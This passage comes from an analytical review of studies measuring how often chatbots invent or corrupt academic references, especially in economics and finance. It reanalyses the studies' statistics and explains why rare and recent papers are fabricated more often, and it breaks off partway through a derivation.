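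The prompts at different levels differed in more than specificity. In the published examples, the level 3 prompt uses the word "explain" where the others ask for a summary, and it requests a list with the author, year and journal of each paper. Its topic, the rise of electric vehicles, is also fairly recent. Any of these differences could have raised the rate. Buchanan's explanation is that the training data contain less about narrow topics, and the result for depression and the two less-studied disorders in Linardon's experiment is consistent with this.

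*How ChatGPT works from geography and Stephen Wolfram*, a later post on Economist Writing Every Day, interprets the same data more favourably, noting that ChatGPT often cited very famous books correctly and that more than half of what it wrote was good. This describes the averages fairly, but it offers little reassurance to someone researching a narrow question, who is less likely to know the literature well enough to notice an invented paper.

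### Fifteen topics in finance

Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, tested three chatbots between 1 August and 14 September 2024: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Advanced and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering. They asked each chatbot for a literature review of ten unique references from journal articles on each of 15 finance topics, so each supplied 150 references. They do not report whether any of the chatbots searched the web.

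The researchers looked for each article in the journal cited, on Google Scholar and on publishers' websites. They compared its title, authors, journal and year with the reference and scored the result on two scales. The all-or-nothing scale gives 1 if any of the four fields is wrong and 0 otherwise. The four-part scale gives *m*/4, where *m* is the number of wrong fields.

John Pratt published "Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large" in *Econometrica* in 1964. If a chatbot gave the correct title and year but credited the article to Kenneth Arrow and placed it in the *Journal of Finance*, the researchers would check the other fields against Pratt's article because the title exists. The author and journal would be wrong, so the reference would score 1 on the all-or-nothing scale and 2/4, or 0.5, on the four-part scale. If only the year were wrong, the scores would be 1 and 0.25.

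If a title does not exist, the procedure checks the authors next. If they are real, it then checks the journal and year; if they are not, it counts all four fields as wrong. An invented title credited to Pratt in *Econometrica*, 1964, could therefore score 0.25 on the four-part scale. This is half the score of the reference to Arrow, although Pratt's article exists and the invented one does not, because the scale measures how much of a reference is wrong, not whether the work exists.

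| Chatbot | All-or-nothing scale | Four-part scale | Old topics, all-or-nothing | New topics, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 10.8% | 11.3% | 30.0% |
| o1-preview | 21.3% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini Advanced | 76.7% | 52.7% | 72.5% | 81.4% |

Neither scale measures the fabrication rate, but the all-or-nothing figure is an upper limit on it, since every reference to a nonexistent work has at least its title wrong. GPT-4o made errors in 30 references (20.0%), with 65 wrong fields among them (10.8% of all fields), so at most 11 references can have had all four fields wrong. Some of the others may still have been fabricated, with a made-up title attached to real authors.

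Erdem and colleagues point out that their 20% for GPT-4o is close to Walters and Wilder's 18% for GPT-4, but the 18% excludes real works cited with substantive errors. Including them raises the figure to about 38%, which is closer to what the all-or-nothing scale measures. On that comparison, GPT-4o did considerably better in finance than GPT-4 did on general topics, though the tasks differ and Walters and Wilder checked more fields in each citation.

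#### How much 150 references can show

The published 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o, 13.6% to 26.4%, treats the 150 references as independent. They were not, because the errors were concentrated in a few topics. Eight of the ten references on cybersecurity in financial services had an error, while four other topics had none.

The published rates for each topic are enough to correct for this. GPT-4o's 15 topic rates have a variance of 0.05, so the variance of their average is 0.05/15, or 0.0033. With *n* independent references and an error rate of 20%, the variance would be 0.2 × 0.8/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *n* = 48. By the same calculation, o1-preview's 150 references are equivalent to about 37 independent ones and Gemini's to about 24. Intervals that account for the clustering are much wider, at roughly 8% to 32% for GPT-4o, 7% to 36% for o1-preview and 58% to 95% for Gemini.

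Gemini's poor result holds after the correction. It did worse than GPT-4o on 13 of the 15 topics and matched it on the other two. The two OpenAI models' results are too similar to tell apart, so they provide no evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped.

#### Old and new topics

All three chatbots made more errors on new topics. The researchers classed a topic as new if the real papers cited on it were, on average, less than ten years old. They calculated the average age for each chatbot and then averaged those figures across the chatbots. Seven topics were new, including decentralised finance and the regulation of AI in finance, and eight were old, including credit scoring and behavioural finance.

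The chatbots' own answers determine the age of a topic, so if a chatbot can correctly cite only the older papers on a young subject, the subject will look older than it is. The labels mostly look sensible, though. A bigger problem is that two topics, cybersecurity and decentralised finance, account for much of the gap. Without them, the rate for new topics falls from 30.0% to 18% for GPT-4o and from 37.1% to 20% for o1-preview.

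The significance tests compare topics rather than single references, which is the right choice given the clustering, but it leaves only seven topics against eight. On the all-or-nothing scale, the difference is significant at the 5% level for o1-preview (*p* = 0.04) but not for GPT-4o (*p* = 0.14) or Gemini (*p* = 0.62). The researchers say they can safely conclude that Gemini's rate does not depend on the age of the topic. That is too strong, because seven of the 15 topics had an error in every Gemini reference and left no room for a difference to show. (One printed test statistic, 6.00 for o1-preview on the four-part scale, must be a slip. The topic rates give about 2.2, which fits the printed *p*-value of 0.07.)

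*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of ten models in four fields outside economics, found an effect in the same direction. All ten models had more unmatched references when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work.

In the finance paper, Erdem and colleagues wrongly state that Buchanan's result "contrasts with" a 2023 study of healthcare references by Chen and Chen. Buchanan found more invented references for more specific prompts, and Chen and Chen likewise reported fewer hallucinations on broad topics than on narrow ones.

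### The JEL prompts again, with search

In June 2023, Buchanan thought it "very possible" that a fix for fake citations would come soon, and suggested that the GPT-3.5 results could serve as a benchmark of progress. After the GPT-4 results, she still expected a quick solution because fake citations were easy to catch, but she was less hopeful about hallucinations in general.

In April 2025, her team gave the JEL prompts to GPT-4o with web search. At least a third of the references were not real, according to *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*, on Economist Writing Every Day. Although the prompt asked for published papers and their journals, GPT-4o also drew on weak sources such as Investopedia, a website that explains financial terms. Some of the references to sources other than journal articles also contained errors. The full manuscript is on SSRN, a working-paper repository that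 Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

About two years after the first run, GPT-4o, a newer model that could look papers up, had a fabrication rate no lower than GPT-3.5's "more than 30%" and higher than GPT-4's "over 20%". The team did not run GPT-4o on the prompts without search, so we can't conclude that search made things worse. The 2025 post does not give the number of references, define "not real", or report how often GPT-4o searched. The prompt wording may also have changed slightly, since the post quotes a request for a separate list of citations, which appears only at level 3 in the 2023 examples.

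Other results for GPT-4o vary widely by task. On finance topics, 20% of its references contained an error of any kind. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025), a guide to using AI agents in economics, cites a benchmark of literature synthesis in which GPT-4o without retrieval hallucinated 78% to 90% of its citations. Listing ten articles on behavioural finance is an easier task for the model than synthesising a research literature.

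### "User error"

An obvious objection to the 2025 rerun is that it covered only one model. A user of X complained that the manuscript "only tested 4o" and added that GPT-4o was arguably so bad that they almost never used it. Buchanan responded in *Hallucination as a User Error*, another post on Economist Writing Every Day. She did not dispute the point about GPT-4o, but predicted that people will come to blame users for hallucinations, saying they should have chosen a better model, written a better prompt or not given a language model the task at all. She noted that people had known for more than two years that general models invent citations.

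It is unclear how far Buchanan herself accepts this view. She compares the user to someone trying to drill a hole with a screwdriver, but she also says that people are always looking for someone to blame.

Choosing a better model can help. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 45.3% of references from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, failed its check, compared with 11.4% from GPT-5-mini. The models worked without search, and the check also fails some references to real works, since a correct title alone earns only 60 of the 80 points needed to pass. But newer models don't always do better. In the same audit, references from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 56.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. An economist choosing between GPT-4o and the newer o1-preview in September 2024 would have gained nothing by picking o1-preview.

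The case for better prompts is weaker. Buchanan's team had already told GPT-4o to cite published papers and name the journals, but it still cited Investopedia. Stricter instructions may even make citations worse. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot and checked the references automatically against three databases. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result suggests that firmly asking for sources does not ensure reliable ones.

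Even if finding literature is the wrong task for a chatbot, many economists will keep using chatbots for it because it saves time. In *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025), the Australian economist John Quiggin describes using OpenAI's deep research agent to explore unfamiliar literature for a book on population decline. He asks for the DOI or ISBN of each work, locates the work immediately, and reads the abstract or a review to confirm that the agent's summary is reasonably accurate. He thinks it is good that people know about hallucinations because it forces them to check references, which authors who copy citations from earlier papers often fail to do.

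Quiggin's routine would catch fabricated citations and the more obvious cases where a cited paper doesn't support the claim. It would miss a claim that the abstract supports but the full paper qualifies. He accepts that risk and argues that if an abstract is wrong, its authors are to blame. Users can reasonably take responsibility for such checks, but only if they know the checks are necessary.

### Chatbots in 2026

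No one appears to have published a rerun of the JEL prompts on a model newer than GPT-4o. The only known economics test of 2026 chatbots is a small student pilot at Florida State University, *Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations in Urban Economics*, by Gutierrez, Lobodzinski and colleagues. In February 2026, they asked each of five chatbots for ten peer-reviewed empirical papers, with DOIs, from 2015 to 2020 on how short-term rentals affect urban rents. They ran the prompt three times on each chatbot, for 30 references per chatbot. They do not name the chatbot versions.

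Gutierrez and colleagues use "hallucination" both for references they could not verify, which they call "extrinsic", and for real, properly cited papers that fall outside the question, which they call "intrinsic".

| Chatbot | Could not be verified | Real but off topic | Total, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Grok | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Copilot | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| ChatGPT | 15 | 7 | 22 |
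| Gemini | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The students rank the chatbots by the total, which puts Gemini second. The number of unverifiable references is a better measure of fabrication, and Gemini comes last on it, with 17 out of 30. Claude comes first on both measures, and all but one of its failures were real papers on the wrong subject, which a reader can discard after glancing at the abstract.

The first reference was sound in all 15 answers, from which the students conclude that accuracy falls as the list gets longer. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If position made no difference, the probability of a sound first reference from all five chatbots would be the product of their overall success rates, 0.667 × 0.433 × 0.400 × 0.367 × 0.267, or about 1 in 90. (This counts each chatbot once, because it may have given the same first reference in all three runs.) A plausible reason is that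 the best-known paper comes first. But the students do not give the rate for each position, so there is no evidence here that accuracy keeps falling from the second reference to the tenth.

A single question in urban economics can't establish which chatbot is best for economists. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025) got almost the opposite result for Claude and Grok in *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*. In February 2025, they asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five disciplines, of which sociology was the closest to economics. Grok and DeepSeek produced no false references, while Claude, Copilot and Perplexity were the three worst. The models behind the chatbots may well have changed in the year between the tests, and the requests were very different. A chatbot asked for ten relevant references "in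 the field of Sociology" can list the classics, but few classics exist on short-term rentals, and fewer still from a period of six years. The broader request may explain why Grok did better in the earlier test, but it cannot explain why Claude did worse.

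## Questions that ask for a number, a solution or a source

Buchanan, Erdem, Gutierrez and their colleagues asked chatbots for papers on a topic. Economists also ask for a figure and the paper it comes from. The answer then contains three claims: the value is right, the source exists, and the value appears in the source. The first or third claim can be false while the other two are true. If the source does not exist, the third claim is also false, but the value may still be right.

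### The value, the source and the link between them

The short-run price elasticity of US gasoline demand makes a good example because it has changed a great deal. Hughes, Knittel and Sperling (2008), in *Evidence of a Shift in the Short-Run Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand*, estimated it for November 1975 to November 1980 and for March 2001 to March 2006, with the same kind of data and the same models. Their basic model is

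ln G = b₀ + b₁ ln P + b₂ ln Y + month effects + error

where G is monthly gasoline consumption per person, P is the real price and Y is real disposable income per person. Because G and P are both in logarithms, b₁ is the price elasticity. The estimate is −0.335 for the earlier period and −0.042 for the later one, so a 10% price rise would have cut consumption by about 3% in the late 1970s but by only 0.4% in the early 2000s. Across all their models, the estimates range from −0.21 to −0.34 for 1975–80 and from −0.034 to −0.077 for 2001–06.

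Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the elasticity in 2001–06, with a source. The four answers below and the paper by Harlow and Reyes are made up for illustration.

| Constructed answer | Is the value right? | Does the source exist? | Does the source report the value? | Existence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About −0.04 (Hughes, Knittel and Sperling, 2008) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| About −0.04 (Harlow and Reyes, 2009) | Yes | No | No | Fails |
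| About −0.34 (Hughes, Knittel and Sperling, 2008) | No | Yes | Only for 1975–80 | Passes |
| About −0.04 (Espey, 1998) | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |

Espey's paper is a real survey of more than 300 earlier estimates, but it came out before 2001, so it can't contain a value for 2001–06.

The existence check rejects only the answer that cites Harlow and Reyes, although its value is right. It passes the answer of −0.34, which is eight times too large. That mistake would matter to someone designing a fuel tax, because in the model above, cutting consumption by 1% takes a price rise of about 3% if the elasticity is −0.335 and about 27% if it is −0.042. Searching the paper for the number wouldn't expose the mistake either, because −0.34 appears in the abstract, so the reader has to notice which period it belongs to.

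A chatbot answering from memory could easily give the older figure, because for decades most of what economists wrote about this elasticity put it at around −0.25. Espey's median was −0.23, and an earlier survey by Dahl and Sterner found an average of −0.26.

Even the correct reference can fail a strict check. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper, lists the article by Hughes and colleagues at pages 113–134 of *The Energy Journal*, but the printed page numbers in a copy on a University of Colorado server start at 93.

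The economics and finance experiments don't show how often chatbots go wrong in each of these ways. Buchanan, Erdem, Gutierrez and their colleagues checked references, not figures, so their results don't include a fabrication rate for questions that ask for a number.

### Economic judgement from memory

The evidence on whether models agree with economists is better. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models 885 statements about economics and economic policy. Panels of leading economists in the US and Europe had already voted on them for the Clark Center's regular polls. Each model had to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul counted a match when the model chose the experts' most common answer.

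| Model | Matches | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.62% | 6.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.24% | 8.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.87% | 6.49 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.64% | 7.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.20% | 8.41 |

The experts' mean confidence was 5.78. Grok 4.1 was the most confident of these five models and matched the experts least often. Its stated confidence would therefore mislead anyone choosing between models, although these averages don't show whether a given model is more confident when it is right.

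This is a test of opinion, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can recall an elasticity. A match does not prove that an answer is correct, since, as Gürdal and Torul point out, the most common answer may have the support of only 40% of the experts. The experts also chose "agree" more often than any other answer, and the models chose it about 60% of the time, so some matches may come from a general tendency to agree.

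Match rates fell for statements from after 2019. Once Gürdal and Torul controlled for the experts' disagreement and uncertainty, about three quarters of the decline disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. The models did worse on contested questions, which were more common in recent years. Disagreement matters for numerical questions too, because when economists disagree about an elasticity, no single value will have appeared repeatedly in a model's training data.

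### Theorems that do not exist

A mathematical proof can depend on a cited theorem much as an economic argument depends on a cited estimate. Citing a theorem involves the same three claims: the theorem is true, the source exists, and the source states the theorem. However, a mathematician can prove a true theorem without its source, while estimating an elasticity requires data.

Theorems are also easy to misquote. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval, such as all numbers from 0 to 1 including both ends, reaches a maximum. A chatbot might cite a real textbook for the same claim about an interval without its endpoints. Checking that the textbook exists would not reveal that the claim is false. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because it gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it.

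Graders have found invented sources in AI models' solutions to olympiad problems. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. People with experience of top-level competitions marked the solutions. Petrov and colleagues describe citing non-existent sources as one of the most frequent mistakes made by an experimental March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model made this mistake especially often on problems it could not solve.

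Problem 6 is about dividing cupcakes arranged in a circle among people with different tastes, so that everyone gets a share they value at 1 or more. In all four attempts, Gemini cited works that the graders could not find, and all four scored zero. The paper gives no such count for the other problems.

Petrov and colleagues suspect that Gemini learned to look things up during training and, when it has no internet access, writes a convincing citation instead. They did not test this. Web access during training can't be necessary for the behaviour, because GPT-3.5 invented references in 2023 without it. But it might explain why the problem stood out in Gemini.

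Models have become far better at mathematics since then, but they still invent sources. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, built an open-source system in which several AI agents plan, write and check proofs for research-level problems. They found errors in "a high percentage" of the citations that Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 produced when no agent was checking them, but they don't give the percentage. The errors include web addresses that don't exist, results credited to the wrong source, and sources that don't contain the claimed statement, so the percentage would cover corrupted and unsupported citations as well as fabricated ones. *ResearchMath-14K* is the better source on how common fabricated references are in research mathematics, because it counts them per answer.

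The QED system checks whether a cited source contains the exact statement the proof uses, not just whether the source exists. With GPT-5.5 both writing and checking, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians agreed with all 17 verdicts. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs the system accepts were wrong, a set of 17 would contain no errors about one time in 20. The result also doesn't show how well the citation check works on its own, because the system also checks the logic of every step.

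*QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, is weaker evidence of fabricated citations than it first appears. In its case study "Fake Citation & Fabricated Construction", models supposedly invented research papers for a problem in discrete mathematics, but the graders' comments describe other faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a construction that appears to be impossible. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the correct reference but didn't explain its central idea. OpenAI's o3-deep-research identified an existing result, but its answer was cut off before the full reference.

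### Ten models and three kinds of request

The wording of a request affects how many references are wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by M. Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University. Naser gave ten models, all without search, prompts on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and language processing and AI. There were three kinds of prompt:

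- **Free recall.** The model had to list at least eight papers and cite only papers it was confident existed. One version asked for the "most important and influential" papers on the topic, which Naser calls the seminal framing. The other asked for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)".
- **Candidate pool.** The model received a list of papers and had to choose the five most relevant.
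- **Control.** The model had to explain the topic without citing anything.

The models wrote 15,150 answers containing 69,557 citations. Naser searched for each citation in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as a hallucination. By this rule, 41.7% of all the citations were hallucinations, and the rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rates also ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering.

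Most of these "hallucinations" were probably references to real works. Of the citations that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations in this range and 75 with lower scores, and it found that 71 of the first group and 8 of the second were real. If these proportions hold across the dataset, about 60% of the citations that failed refer to real works, and the share of citations that refer to nothing falls from 41.7% to about 17%. The ranking of models also depends on the threshold. With 65 as the pass mark, failure rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last.

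#### Recent and seminal works

When the prompt asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the citations failed, compared with 55.0% when it asked for seminal works. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. A citation again needed a score of 80 to pass, so many of the failed citations in both groups refer to real works.

These two rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The 74.1% rate is higher than even the worst model's average, and both 74.1% and 55.0% are above the overall rate of 41.7%. The total must therefore include many other citations that rarely failed, but the paper does not explain where they came from.

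The candidate-pool answers are the likely explanation, because a model choosing from a list is unlikely to invent a paper. The numbers roughly fit this explanation. Each model wrote 1,515 answers: 303 to control prompts, 606 to free-recall prompts and, by subtraction, 606 to candidate-pool prompts. If no candidate-pool citation failed and the two free-recall framings produced equal numbers of citations, free recall accounts for about 45,000 citations, or 7.4 per answer, where the prompts asked for at least eight. The candidate pools account for about 24,600, or 4.1 per answer, where the prompts asked for five. However, the published test statistic for the difference between the framings (a chi-squared of 917.6) does not fit, because it implies about 23,000 free-recall citations at these rates, not 45,000.

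If this explanation is right, the averages for the ten models understate how often they fail when answering from memory, and the order of the models could change too. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 citations. If it chose five papers from every list, as instructed, 3,030 of its citations came from the lists and 525 from memory. All 406 of its failures could be among those 525, a failure rate of 77%. This is an extreme case, but the published totals do not rule it out, so GPT-5-mini's advantage over GPT-4o-mini (11.4% against 45.3%) may be much smaller than it looks.

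### Does asking for citations cause fabrication?

None of the 3,030 control answers contained a citation. However, the control prompt, which Naser describes as unprompted, includes two instructions not to cite specific papers. The result shows that ten models can follow this instruction, but not what they would do if nobody mentioned citations. It therefore doesn't support Naser's conclusion that hallucinated citations seem to be "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic".

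Gemini 2.5 Pro's olympiad solutions suggest that some models would cite sources without being asked, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of Naser's ten models. Petrov and colleagues asked for a thorough proof with every important step and did not mention references, yet Gemini supplied some that the graders could not find.

Even a neutral control would answer only part of the question. The number of false citations in an answer is

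false citations = citations given × share of them that are false

A model that gives no citations gives no false ones, whatever share would have been false if it had cited. A control condition can therefore show what makes a model cite, but not why its citations are false. Naser's other results are more informative about that because all ten models received the same prompts. The prompt alone can't explain why some models did so much better than others. It also can't easily explain the gap between structural engineering and AI, since only the topic changed. The share of citations that are false depends on both the request and what the model has learned.

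The free-recall prompt also contained conflicting instructions, since it asked for at least eight papers but only ones the model was confident existed. A model confident about only three papers could not follow both instructions. Training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance would push the model towards listing eight.

Telling a chatbot not to cite anything would prevent fabricated citations, but it wouldn't make the figures more accurate. An incorrect elasticity of −0.34 for 2001–06 is still incorrect without a source, and the reader has no citation to look up. Davis and Mahmoud found signs of this trade-off when they compared strict citation requirements with unconstrained prompts. They conclude that hallucination depends on the structure of the task, not just the difficulty of the topic.

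### Year limits, surveys and other constraints

Not every strict demand on a model makes its references worse. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared five versions of the same request. Their main interest was software engineering, but only 24 of their 144 questions were about software engineering or computer science. The other 120 were split equally among natural sciences, medicine, social sciences, humanities and interdisciplinary topics. A typical question began "What evidence supports...".

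The baseline prompt asked for one academic paragraph with exactly five references. A second prompt added a range of publication years, usually five years long and always ending in 2025. A third asked for a literature survey, divided into three or four approaches, with eight references. A fourth told the model not to claim access to documents from its training, as the operator of a commercial writing assistant might. The last combined all these constraints and asked for eight references.

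Four models answered every version from memory, which produced 17,443 citations. Zhao, Tang and Qian searched for each one in Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored the best candidate with

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

where each part runs from 0 to 1. They labelled a citation as existing if it scored at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60 or had no candidate, and as unresolved if it fell in between. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage existing and the second is the percentage fabricated.

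| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 9.0 / 44.2 | 6.8 / 36.9 |
| Range of years | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.4 / 45.5 | 1.1 / 39.4 |
| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 2.0 / 54.7 | 3.8 / 43.6 |
| No claim of access to training documents | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 7.8 / 41.0 | 4.5 / 39.8 |
| All constraints | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.1 / 50.7 | 0.8 / 38.6 |

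Between 36% and 61% of the citations in each cell were unresolved. People checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, but could not classify the other 15. If the same proportions apply to Claude Sonnet's baseline answers, the fabricated share rises from 15.7% to about 37%. The second number in each cell is therefore probably too low.

GPT-4o and the two smaller models date from 2024, and newer models may well score higher, so the comparison between prompts is more useful than the rates.

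#### Limiting the years

Of the single constraints, the range of years caused the largest drop in the share of citations that could be confirmed. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. Yet at most 2.6% of any model's references had a year outside the range, so software that checked only the dates would have approved nearly all of them, whether or not the works existed.

Some of the drop could come from real papers with altered dates. A reference with the right title, authors and venue but a year that is off by more than one scores exactly 0.85, and any other small error makes it unresolved. Altered dates can't explain the whole drop, because Claude Sonnet's fabricated share more than doubled, and a reference with a correct title scores at least 0.60 and never counts as fabricated. Some of the years in the range also came after these models' training data ended, so the models could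 not have been trained on papers from those years.

This agrees with Naser's result for recent advances, even though the two experiments used different questions and had no models in common.

#### Asking for a survey

When Claude Sonnet had to write a survey, the share of its citations that could be confirmed rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 16.2 percentage points. The survey prompt also asked for more references, so the average number of confirmed references per answer rose from about 1.9 to 3.8, and the average number of fabricated ones rose from about 0.8 to 1.3.

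GPT-4o's confirmed share barely changed, and both smaller models did worse. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet can draw on more real references. Asking for a survey of several approaches also gives the model more freedom to choose famous papers, which may help if it knows enough of them, while limiting the papers to a range of years removes that freedom.

The instruction not to claim access to training documents had little effect. The share of references that could be confirmed fell by six percentage points for GPT-4o and about two for Llama. Both drops were barely statistically significant, and the changes for Claude Sonnet and Qwen could easily be due to chance. Llama also gave DOIs less often, which made its references harder to confirm.

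Someone who wants a current value for the gasoline elasticity has good reason to ask for recent estimates, since those from the 1970s are badly out of date. But of all the constraints, limiting the years made references least reliable. The question is also narrow, and narrow topics had the highest fabrication rates in Buchanan's JEL prompts. Leaving out the dates would probably produce more real papers, but the user would then have to check that each estimate covers the right period.

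## Why little-cited and recent works are invented most often

Recent papers and papers on narrow topics appear only a few times in a model's training data, or not at all. A model answering from memory reliably reproduces only references that occurred many times in that data. For rarer ones, it fills in the missing details with names, words and numbers typical of such references.

### What repetition does

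Each time a reference appears during training, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce each of its tokens after the ones before it. A reference is correct only if every token is correct, so these probabilities multiply. If a reference has 40 tokens and each correct one has a probability of 0.95, the model writes the whole reference correctly 13% of the time. At 0.99 this rises to 67%, and at 0.999 to 96%.

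In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The correct answer is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). GPT-4o gave the correct university but the wrong year, 2002, and the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek named a dissertation on algebraic methods at Harvard, and Llama named one on games at MIT. All three wrong titles suit a researcher in Kalai's field. Large models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong, because it appears so often in their training data.

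### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 reproduces famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. The model had no search access, and its training data ended in June 2024. Niimi asked for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 computer science topics and used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in the training data.

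The prompt required GPT-4.1 to return a machine-readable list with fixed fields and no explanation. The model could leave a field blank if unsure, but the prompt gave no explicit option to name fewer than five papers. Niimi acknowledges that this format effectively ruled out "I don't know".

Niimi looked up each title on Google Scholar. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 were corrupted and 17 were fabricated. For the real papers, Niimi compared the generated details with the true ones using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical texts. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. On the fitted line, it is about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. (The correlation covers 81 papers, although the counts above imply 83 real ones.)

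Another of Niimi's comparisons, between highly cited and less-cited references, is weaker than it looks. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if correct, 1 if corrupted and 0 if fabricated, then split all 100 into high and low groups at the median of 818 citations. The high group averaged 1.245 and the low group 0.725. But a paper that does not exist has no citations, so the fabricated references presumably all fell into the low group. The published averages fit this exactly if the high group had 49 references and the low group had 51. Without the 17 fabricated references, the low group's average would be about 1.09, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 to 0.16.

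#### Is 1,000 citations enough?

Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost verbatim above about 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), a longer analysis of the same 100 references, sets the threshold at 1,248, the lowest citation count among the references that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. GPT-4.1 still made errors in many references above that threshold. For example, a 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation has 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 gave it the wrong year, venue and pages.

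The longer analysis also reports a transition at about 90 citations, where a fitted S-shaped curve is halfway between the lowest and highest similarity in the sample. Any such curve has a midpoint, so this one is not evidence of a sudden change in how the model recalls papers.

Among the 68 corrupted references, the accuracy of titles and first authors rose steadily with citation count. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to titles and first authors appearing in many kinds of text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

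The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when research on the topic was active. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and used 2023 as the sample year. In all four errors that Niimi prints in full next to the real record, GPT-4.1 wrote 2023, while the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

One of the four shows that fame can cause errors too. Ian Goodfellow and co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 combined the 2020 article's authors and journal with the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which neither article has. Niimi attributes this to interference between similar, often repeated references.

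These results come from one model and one discipline. Citation habits differ between fields, so 1,000 citations may not mean the same thing in economics. Niimi also collected the citation counts in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's training data ended. A paper from early 2024 may have gained most of its citations in those months, too late to be in the training data.

### Writing a reference is at least as hard as judging one

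Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, give a statistical reason why a model completes a rare reference falsely instead of stopping, something Niimi's results do not explain. Their reason applies to a *base model*, a language model that has finished the first stage of training (pretraining) but not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot.

They compare writing with judging. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. In the judging test, half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. Any base model can act as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and otherwise rejects it. (This is different from asking a chatbot whether a paper exists.) Then

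error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a text from E. δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the texts it accepts and the total probability of those texts in the source.

Suppose that the model accepts 10% of the false texts and rejects 20% of the valid ones, weighted by how often they occur. The misjudgement rate is 15%, because the test contains equal numbers of each. The bound follows in two steps:

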